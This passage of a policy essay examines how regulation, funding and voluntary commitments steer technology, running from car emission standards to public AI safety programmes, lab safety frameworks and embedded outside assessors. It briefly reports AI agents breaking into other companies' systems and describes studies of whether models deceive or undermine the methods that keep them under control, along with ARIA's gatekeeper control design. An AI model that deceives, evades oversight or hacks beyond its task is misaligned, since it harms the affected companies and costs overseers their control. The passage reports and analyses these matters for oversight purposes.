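This is good evidence of an effect, but the firms in the market held only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the market raised the total by only about 1 per cent. I4CE's *Low-carbon innovation is up, but not because of the EU ETS* (2013), an account of the same research, notes that low-carbon patenting in Europe had surged since 2005, but that the market affected too few companies to explain the surge. Simply comparing patents before and after 2005 would therefore have greatly overstated the market's effect. A higher price might have achieved more,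 since permits were cheap for much of the period and almost worthless in 2007.

A firm that invents a cleaner technology may not use it. Calel found that the carbon market led British companies to develop new technologies rather than adopt existing ones, and thinks this was probably because of the state of the technologies available to them. A delay between invention and use matters less for a problem that builds up over decades, such as climate change, than for a product that could cause a disaster next year.

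### Limits that existing cars could not meet

A government can also set a standard that no existing product meets and leave companies to work out how to comply. This is usually called "technology-forcing" regulation, and Equitable Growth (2016), an American think tank, cites the US Clean Air Act of 1970 as an example. The act required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by 90 per cent in 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent in 1976 models. The maximum fine was $10,000 per car, when a typical new car cost about $3,500.

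In theory, this penalty was more than enough to reverse any carmaker's choice. But the companies said they could not comply in time, and few people believed that the government would shut down General Motors. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes a "safety valve" that Congress had included, which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year. Between 1972 and 1975, the agency assessed the technology and held hearings to decide whether to do so.

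| Year | What happened to the targets |
|---|---|
| 1973 | A court told the EPA to reconsider its refusal of a delay; it then postponed the targets by a year and set weaker interim limits, stricter in California than elsewhere |
| 1974 | Congress postponed the targets again |
| 1975 | The EPA granted another year, because it feared that the new technology would produce sulphuric acid |
| 1977 | Congress moved the deadlines to 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides |

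Most existing engines could not meet even the interim limits. General Motors introduced the catalytic converter, which turns harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones, in 1974, and most American cars of the 1975 model year had one. Because lead ruins the converter, the EPA also had to change the fuel. According to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, the agency's 1974 rules required the new cars to run on unleaded petrol. By 1981 most new cars had a more advanced converter that also reduced nitrogen oxides.

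Catalytic converters have cut carbon monoxide by as much as 96 per cent and nitrogen oxides by as much as 76 per cent, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. Resilience's *How California's war on smog…* (2026) puts the total improvement in American cars since 1970 at 99 per cent, a figure that includes the effect of later, stricter rules.

The carmakers would almost certainly not have done this so soon without the law. Inventors had been working on exhaust catalysts since the 1950s, but a buyer who paid extra for one would have got almost none of the benefit, because the cleaner air would have been shared by the whole city. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting it. Britain offers a rough comparison. Few new cars there had converters until European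 rules made them practically compulsory at the start of 1993, although many of the same companies had been fitting them to cars sold in America since the 1970s.

### Standards for carbon dioxide

Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, tested whether more recent standards also redirect invention, using limits on cars' fuel use or carbon dioxide emissions between 2000 and 2016. Earlier studies of such limits found no effect on green patents, but they measured only the level of each standard, even when most cars already met it. Rozendaal and Vollebergh instead measured how much the average manufacturer had to improve each year to meet the standard by its deadline. If the average car emits 140 grams per kilometre and the limit in five years will be 115, the required improvement is 5 grams a year.

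They added one to this measure so that they could include years without a binding standard. A 10 per cent increase in the resulting figure raised clean patenting by almost 2 per cent, and a 10 per cent increase in fuel tax raised it by almost 3 per cent. The effect of the standards came from patents for electric and hydrogen vehicles. Unlike Aghion and colleagues, they found no sign that taxes reduced dirty patenting, and standards did not reduce it either. Carmakers can meet a standard partly by improving ordinary engines, so they have reason to work on those as well as on clean vehicles.

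The estimate is too high if governments tightened the standards because they expected electric cars to improve anyway. But the biggest changes came between 2009 and 2013, when electric cars were rare and expensive and carmakers could have met the new limits with combustion engines. The world had about 17,000 electric cars in 2010 and more than 40 million in 2023, though subsidies and cheaper batteries also contributed to that growth.

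The standards also affected companies that did not have to meet them. In *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, Gessner used supply-chain data to show that parts makers developed more low-emission technology when the carmakers they supplied faced stricter limits. Those carmakers also became more likely to buy from new suppliers with expertise in reducing emissions.

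### Responsible innovation without a law

Companies can also practise responsible research and innovation (RRI) voluntarily. Most evidence on this comes from case studies of willing companies. In PRISMA, a European project that ran from 2016 to 2019, researchers helped eight companies in fields such as nanotechnology and self-driving vehicles plan for the social effects of their products. Such a project can show whether managers find this planning useful, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether the planning changed what the companies developed.

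The theory of directed technical change suggests that workshops on responsible innovation will usually have little effect on what firms develop. A workshop could change managers' choice of design by alerting them to a liability they had overlooked. But if they understand the risks and the riskier design is still more profitable, the workshop gives them no financial reason to abandon it.

The evidence on other voluntary schemes is better. American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve safety and reduce pollution, but in its early years the programme had no outside inspections or penalties. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical firms up to 1996 and found that members reduced toxic emissions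 no faster, and possibly more slowly.

In the late 1990s, European carmakers voluntarily promised to reduce the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. Rozendaal and Vollebergh note that only two manufacturers met the target. In 2009 the European Union set a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, with fines for companies that missed it, and the industry reached that average two years early.

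The binding limit clearly worked better, but the official figures exaggerate the difference. High fuel prices and a recession had already made buyers choose smaller cars. Manufacturers also learned to do well in the laboratory test. A typical new car used about 10 per cent more fuel on the road than in the test in the early 2000s, and about 40 per cent more by the mid-2010s.

### The wrong technology, lobbying and moving abroad

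A standard can commit an industry to a technology that turns out to have other faults. The catalytic converter does not reduce carbon dioxide emissions and may have slightly increased them, according to EBSCO. The advanced version also needs a precise balance of air and fuel, which discouraged carmakers from using "lean-burn" engines that mix in more air and use less petrol. Honda had met the original 1975 limits with a lean-burn engine and no converter. Congress never required converters, but its limits covered only the pollutants that worried people in 1970.

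The details of a standard can also reward the wrong change. Japan set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and research cited by Rozendaal and Vollebergh shows that manufacturers made their cars heavier. A fuel tax avoids this problem because it rewards any way of saving fuel. Subsidies may not. Aghion and colleagues found that public research money, most of which was aimed at efficient combustion engines, was associated with more patents for those engines but not for clean cars.

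Lobbying can weaken a standard before it takes effect. From the late 1990s California relaxed its targets for zero-emission cars several times after carmakers failed to meet them, and let hybrids and natural-gas cars count towards them. Rozendaal and Vollebergh think it likely that established manufacturers lobby against stricter standards, but they had no data to measure this. Politicians can also leave a standard in place but remove the penalty, as Congress did in July 2025 when it set the fine for missing American fuel-economy standards at zero. Companies plan new models years ahead, so even the prospect of such a change can make them invest less in cleaner designs. Still, the catalytic converter shows that a standard can transform an industry after repeated delays if the interim limits are demanding.

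Whether companies can avoid a law by moving production abroad depends on what the law covers. Car standards apply to every car sold in a country, so a manufacturer can't avoid them by building the car elsewhere. This is why Aghion and colleagues could find that Japanese and German firms responded to fuel prices in their export markets. A law that covers factories is easier to avoid. The economist Rema Hanna estimated that American multinationals whose plants came under the Clean Air Act's stricter local rules increased their foreign output by about 9 per cent.

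The European carbon market also covers production, but Antoine Dechezleprêtre and four colleagues found no evidence that multinational companies moved their emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014. Permits were cheap and many factories received theirs free, so firms had little reason to move. In theory, a law can work even if some production moves. An earlier version of *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) modelled two groups of countries and found that regulating only the richer group may be enough to prevent an environmental disaster, if clean technology is a good enough substitute for dirty technology.

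### Risks that nobody can measure

Unlike many safety laws, these policies had the advantage of applying to things that governments can measure. Inspectors can test a car's exhaust in an afternoon, and a government can tax each litre of fuel. Nobody can measure the risk of a rare catastrophe this way. Suppose ten firms each run a hazardous facility for ten years, and each facility has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every year. There is a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe will occur. If the annual risk is only 1 in 10,000, that chance is 99 per cent. A regulator can therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about which level of risk the facilities have.

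Liability also works badly for catastrophes, because a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected damage is $1 billion. A firm worth $50 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and it has little financial reason to spend more than $50 million on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers would struggle to price the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

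Regulators of catastrophic risks, including those who write laws on AI, have to rely on substitutes for measuring the risk directly, such as test results, required procedures and safety features. Companies then have a reason to do well on the substitute, whether or not doing so makes their products safer. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust while the cars were driven on the road, but regulators have no equivalent way to check the risk of a catastrophe.

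Specific precautions are easier to enforce. An inspector doesn't need to know the chance of a meltdown to check whether a nuclear power station has the backup pumps that the American regulator ordered after Fukushima. But the regulator has to know which precaution would help before it can write such an order.

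## Public funding for safer AI, measured against the labs' own money

Nobody yet knows which precautions would keep a very capable AI system safe. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments can pay for research into better methods, but frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have far more money than any public programme. The case for public funding therefore depends on whether the labs would leave important work undone.

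### Why companies might underfund safety

A bank that buys an AI model will pay for correct answers and for keeping its data private, so the lab has good reason to work on both. The bank has much less reason to care whether another customer could use the same model to design a virus. Research that mainly protects people other than the customer will therefore tend to get less money than it is worth to society.

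Safety methods are also easy to copy. Suppose a better way to detect deception in AI models would cost $200 million to develop and would save each of four labs $100 million. Together they would save $400 million, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose $100 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The labs could share the cost. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety fund in 2023, but it began with only a little over $10 million.

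Competition makes it harder for one company to act alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing that the company would not pace its development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry did too, and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written to reassure investors, so it is weak evidence of what managers would do in a crisis and better evidence of what they think investors want to hear.

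Daron Acemoglu, who helped develop the theory of directed technical change, and Simon Johnson make a similar argument about jobs in *Power and Progress* (2023). According to *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, they argue that new technology brings broad prosperity only if it makes an extra worker more productive and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. When power looms replaced hand-weavers in Britain, output per worker rose but wages stagnated.

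A company can profit from a technology that makes society poorer. Suppose an employer replaces a worker who earns $40,000 a year with software that costs $38,000 and does the job equally well, and the worker's next job pays $25,000. The employer gains $2,000 and the worker loses $15,000.

In a 2022 working paper, *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz asked when a government should try to change what people invent instead of compensating those who lose out. Compensation would be better if it cost nothing, because society could use the most productive technology and share the proceeds. But taxes have costs and governments often fail to compensate the losers, so they see a case for favouring inventions that raise demand for workers, especially low-paid ones. In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) proposed a way for companies to do this themselves,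 by estimating how much demand for labour an AI system would create and displace, though a company that makes the estimate still has no financial reason to act on it.

### Two objections

One objection to public funding is that governments choose badly. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million over ten years on computers designed for logical reasoning. Ordinary commercial machines soon overtook them, and the later advances in AI came from neural networks instead. Officials also know less than a lab does about how its models fail.

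This is a good argument against funding a single design, but a weaker one against funding many approaches at once, which resembles Collingridge's advice to keep several technical options open. A funder can also stop a project when the technology changes, although public agencies often find that difficult.

The other objection is that customers want safe products too. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Many of them would leave if its models regularly deleted their files, so labs will probably pay for that kind of safety without public money. But some customers would also pay for a model that refuses fewer requests, and nobody is yet buying protection against failures of future systems. Public money is likely to add more in these neglected areas than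 where it pays for reliability that labs can sell.

### What governments fund

Public programmes differ a good deal in size and purpose, and the largest one here is not mainly about safety.

| Programme | Money | Aim | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, led by AISI in Britain | £27 million in its first round | Make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control | More than 60 research projects |
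| Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA in Britain | £59 million, from mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | Prove mathematically that software and control systems are safe | Research teams and start-ups |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, run by the US National Science Foundation | $20 million planned from 2023 | Find ways to guarantee the safety of systems that learn from data | Mostly university researchers |
| ELSA, funded by the European Union | About €7.5 million from 2022 | Build a research network on secure and safe AI | 26 universities, institutes and companies |
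| Genesis Mission, run by the US Department of Energy | More than $320 million announced in December 2025 | Speed up science with AI | National laboratories, universities and companies |

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million for research grants, computing time and investment in start-ups, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. It attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and at first funded 60, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

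The projects take different approaches. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A group of economists is studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems in check. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. If one approach fails, the others can continue, which partly addresses the complaint that governments pick winners.

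The institute said it would open another round in the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The interruption could waste some of the money, because scientists who have made the effort to change subject may go back to their old one when a grant ends.

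### ARIA's change of plan

Safeguarded AI began with a more ambitious idea, a "gatekeeper" that would stand between an AI system and the world. People would first build a mathematical model of something the AI was to control, such as a power grid. They would then specify what must not happen, for example by capping the probability of a blackout. The AI would have to supply a certificate, a kind of proof that its plan stayed within the limit, and a small trusted program would check the certificate before the plan was carried out. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people would not have to understand how the AI reached its plan.

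The guarantee is only as good as the mathematical model and the specification. Engineers can describe a power grid fairly well, but it would be much harder to write a formula for every way a conversation with a chatbot could harm someone.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the AI part of this system. ARIA said the winner would also have to improve on existing standards of governance and security, so the award would have been a rare test of a demanding safety condition. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to its software tools.

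In the May 2026 revision of the programme plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on protecting society from the effects of AI, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that progress in AI had disproved an earlier hypothesis that high-risk systems might not become openly available. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for uses in physical systems, although existing projects could finish.

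ARIA was well informed but still misjudged the technology within two years, which is a fair criticism for sceptics of steering to make. It did notice the mistake, and avoided spending £18 million on work the labs were likely to do themselves. Losing the original aim of changing how companies deploy powerful AI is more serious. The new tools may make software safer, but a lab can ignore them and release its models as before.

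ARIA is releasing the tools free of charge and hopes that labs will use them. Dalrymple thinks labs could use them to train new models on difficult exercises, with a proof checker that is hard to fool. Such training could make AI-written code more reliable, but it could also make the models more capable in general, in which case public money would have supported both the safety measures and the technology that needs them.

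### The American and European programmes

The National Science Foundation's programme funded work on the problem ARIA started with, how to guarantee that a system that learns from data will behave safely. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, contributed to the programme. In the first of two planned rounds, the programme gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, about $1 million each on average. A grant of that size can pay for a few doctoral students and some computing time, but not for experiments on models as large as those frontier labs train.

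The European Union has spread similar work across its research programmes. The ELSA network connects groups that study, among other things, how to stop attackers from fooling AI systems. In 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside experts to help it assess dangerous abilities in general-purpose models. These contracts support enforcement of the EU's AI law more than new safety methods, but the work could give officials some of the knowledge they need to write good rules.

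The Genesis Mission uses AI to advance science. It may produce some very valuable research, but its budget should not be counted as spending on AI safety. President Trump created it in November 2025 to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data with AI, and the Department of Energy wants it to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part.

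### What labs have adopted

There is no clear public example of a frontier lab building a method from any of these five programmes into its models. The Alignment Project's grants are too recent for this to count against them. The American and European programmes have had more time, but labs rarely explain where the ideas in their commercial models came from.

The best examples of adoption come from work AISI does itself. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described weaknesses in their safeguards that AISI and its American counterpart had found and the companies had then fixed. These changes in safety practice cost the labs little, protected them from embarrassment, and did not require them to build a different kind of model.

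### A tenth of one per cent

DSIT, the British science ministry, planned to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026 to 2030. Safeguarded AI's £59 million, spread over three and a half years, adds about £17 million a year. The total is about £77 million a year, or roughly $103 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This total excludes the Alignment Project because AISI's share of it may already be in the £60 million.

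OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted costs were therefore $20.9 billion, which is $83.6 billion a year at the same rate. The comparison is

$103 million ÷ $83,600 million ≈ 0.12 per cent.

OpenAI spends as much in 11 hours as these two British programmes spend in a year. The figure for OpenAI is, if anything, too low, because the adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The article also cautions that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

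Other reasonable assumptions don't change the ratio's order of magnitude much. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spent all of it in one year, the ratio would still be about a third of one per cent.

| Assumption | Public spending as a share of the lab's costs |
|---|---|
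| British programmes and OpenAI's latest quarter, as above | 0.12% |
| The extra £120 million all spent in one year | 0.32% |
| Other governments together spend twice as much as Britain | 0.37% |
| OpenAI's costs for the whole of 2025 | 0.30% |
| Anthropic's latest quarter instead of OpenAI's | 0.15% |

The fourth row uses OpenAI's costs of about $34 billion, which is the sum of the revenue and loss in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). OpenAI's rate of spending has more than doubled since then. AISI's planned budget, before the extra money, fell from £66 million to £60 million.

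Public funding is too small relative to the labs' own money for governments to influence a frontier lab the way they influence a university. If Britain offered OpenAI the entire $103 million on strict conditions, the company could refuse with little effect on its finances. Public researchers also cannot afford to train a frontier model, so they need a lab's permission to study one closely.

Comparing AISI's budget with a lab's total spending does not show how much each spends on safety. Most of a lab's money goes on computing power, much of it to answer customers' questions, and AISI's budget pays for testing as well as research. Labs do not publish full accounts of what they spend on safety. If OpenAI spent 1 per cent of its money on safety, that would be $836 million a year, about eight times the British total.

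The ratio also doesn't measure how useful the public research is. From the late 1970s, the US Air Force paid for work at the University of Massachusetts on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed the field there on a budget that was tiny by today's standards, and every leading lab now uses their ideas to train its models. A company that spends $80 billion a year can use published research like this without having paid for it.

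But labs adopted reinforcement learning because it made their products better. A safety method that costs little to run could spread the same way, particularly if customers like it. A method that makes a model slower or less capable, or delays its release, probably would not, however good the research. DARPA's gene-editing switches had the same problem. Public research can lower the cost of a precaution, which makes companies more willing to adopt it and legislators more willing to require it.

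### Public programmes that depend on the labs

Some of the money comes from the labs themselves. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which is about a fifth of the project's total funding and less than OpenAI spends in an hour. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the project. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value to provide, but the Biosecurity Lab could not easily replace them.

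These contributions let researchers do more, but they also give researchers and officials a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A member of OpenAI's board sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, although expert reviewers assessed the full proposals and nothing indicates that a funder interfered. The risk is greater for access to models than for money, because another donor could replace £5.6 million but only OpenAI can provide its unreleased models.

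### A publicly owned lab

Some researchers want governments to build AI themselves. A common proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan for one in 2025 with a budget of €30–35 billion over its first three years. That budget would be very large for public research, but it is about a seventh of what OpenAI now spends in three years.

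Public institutions can build AI models on a smaller scale. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with openly available code and training data. They let website owners opt out of having their material used, and trained the model on more than 1,000 languages. A company might not have thought either choice worth the money. But Apertus was much less capable than the leading commercial models, so it put little pressure on the companies that made them.

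A public lab would be most useful as a source of evidence. If it built a strong safeguard and measured how much it slowed the model, companies could no longer credibly tell a regulator that the safeguard was impossible or ruinously expensive. Such evidence would have helped the American regulator when carmakers said they could not meet the exhaust limits of the 1970s in time. A public lab could do much of this work without the world's most capable model.

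A public lab that tried to match the frontier labs would be riskier. It would compete for the same chips and staff, and politicians would want results to justify the cost, so it could cut the same corners as its rivals. Governments also have commercial and military aims, so giving them control of a lab would not ensure that it developed safer AI.

Private labs could carry on without such a lab. A few proposals would go further and give one international institution the exclusive right to build the most powerful systems. That would end the race among those who complied, but the effect would come from the law that stopped everyone else, and both the United States and China would have to accept that law.

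### Computing power on conditions

Governments could instead offer computing power to companies that follow safety rules. Britain plans to expand its public research computing twentyfold and spend up to £500 million on a Sovereign AI Unit, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In early 2024 the United States offered academics free computing for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, through the first call of its pilot National AI Research Resource.

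Such an offer is more persuasive the more the recipient needs it. Suppose a government offers a lab computing power worth $1 billion a year if it delays each new model for an extra month of testing. A lab with $50 billion in annual sales that expects the delay to cost it 3 per cent of its sales would lose $1.5 billion, so it would refuse. A start-up that spends $20 million a year on computing might accept the same delay in return for $5 million worth of computing power. Offers like this could therefore influence young companies, but would not influence the companies that train the most capable models. Young companies' designs are still flexible, and Howell found that energy grants made the most difference at that stage.

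Those companies already depend on others for computing power. Before its share listing, Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and had signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, according to Tully. It cannot cancel contracts making up about 70 per cent of that value, so it has to keep sales growing to pay for them. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to a leaked financial statement described in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A public offer of a few hundred million dollars would not ease either company's obligations.

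Governments have more leverage when they control something that money cannot readily buy, such as permission to build a data centre, a connection to the electricity grid or a licence to export chips. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal agencies to lease land for large AI data centres. Companies that built on this land would have had to help assess the national security risks of the models they developed there. A lab in a hurry for land and power might well have agreed, because refusing could have delayed it by months.

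President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any lab had trained a model under its terms, and told agencies to speed up permits instead. If a later government brought the conditions back, labs could avoid them by building on private land or abroad. Preventing that would require a law that applied the conditions to every suitable site.

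## Promises, outside assessors and legal duties at AI labs

Governments that cannot offer frontier AI labs enough money to change the labs' plans can ask for public promises, press labs to admit outside assessors, or pass laws. Governments have tried all three since 2023. The effects are hard to judge because the leading labs had already begun some of the precautions governments later asked for. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, dates its first assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to March 2023 in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. AI labs made their first promises to a government four months later.

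### Promises to the White House in 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, and eight more companies signed in September. The commitments included letting outsiders test new models before release, protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

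That study scored the 15 companies, and Apple, which signed in 2024, on how far their public disclosures showed that they had kept each promise. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company could keep its promise and still score low. It might guard its weights well but say little about how, because describing the defences would help a thief. A high score does not prove that the White House changed anything, because the study did not compare companies' behaviour before and after they signed. The leading companies were already doing most of what they promised on outside testing. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The promise may have mattered more to companies that had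 not done such tests before signing, but nobody has measured this.

The wording also left room for commercial choices. The promise to label AI-generated content covered pictures and sound but not text. OpenAI had built a tool that could reliably detect text written by ChatGPT, but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that, in a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said such a tool would put them off. OpenAI broke no promise, but the case suggests that companies may hold back a precaution their customers dislike when nobody requires it.

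### The Seoul frameworks

The next promises were more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded leading developers to write safety frameworks, in which each company would set out which risks it considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. Companies had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish their frameworks.

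Eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The other 12 companies did publish frameworks, and the promise was probably the reason for most of them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before the summit, so the other nine wrote theirs afterwards. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is hard to explain without the promise.

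The documents were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who within it is responsible. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have reached only 52 per cent.

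Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field; nuclear engineers, by comparison, have had decades to develop their methods. Their more serious criticism is that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, or to tell later whether it did what it promised. A company with a vague framework can therefore meet the Seoul promise on paper without changing its practices.

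*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) concludes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. In March 2025, for example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published any safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it had kept the promise, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

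There is better evidence of changed practice at OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first OpenAI model to do so, and the framework required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI might have added safeguards anyway for a model this good at hacking, but a written threshold made it harder to argue that none were needed. Still, OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged when the model had crossed it and decided which safeguards were good enough. It also published the first version of its framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the summit can't have prompted it.

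### The promises of autumn 2026

Governments asked for new promises in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord also covers internal controls and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

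The accord is voluntary, though Trump compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, which gave the companies political support for growth alongside their promises.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", so a company that skips a test can say it was not appropriate. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no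 deadlines and no common limits on risk. After only a few weeks, it is too early to expect results. The Seoul commitments produced documents because each company had to publish something by a certain date, and the Paris Call has no such requirement.

### Assessors with a desk in the building

An outside assessor can check whether a lab is keeping a promise if the lab gives the assessor enough access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed with a similar promise on 12 September.

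Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR was the first outside team to receive employee-level access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR, unlike a bank regulator, cannot order the company to do anything.

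In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each examines an agreed subject. Six people from Apollo are spending four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

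| Assessor | Access | Who controls publication | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can remove information in set categories | No |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | An agreed subject for an agreed time | The assessors publish; OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays | No |
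| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Whatever the lab agrees to | Mostly by agreement with the lab | No |

The companies first wanted more control than this. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Reuters found that both labs had sought to restrict what outside auditors could publish, in negotiations that lasted until October. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also set out principles for assessors in September, including one that gives it time to fix problems before they are made public. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it mainly protects the company when assessors find that its safety tests are inadequate.

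### What METR found, and what it could tell the public

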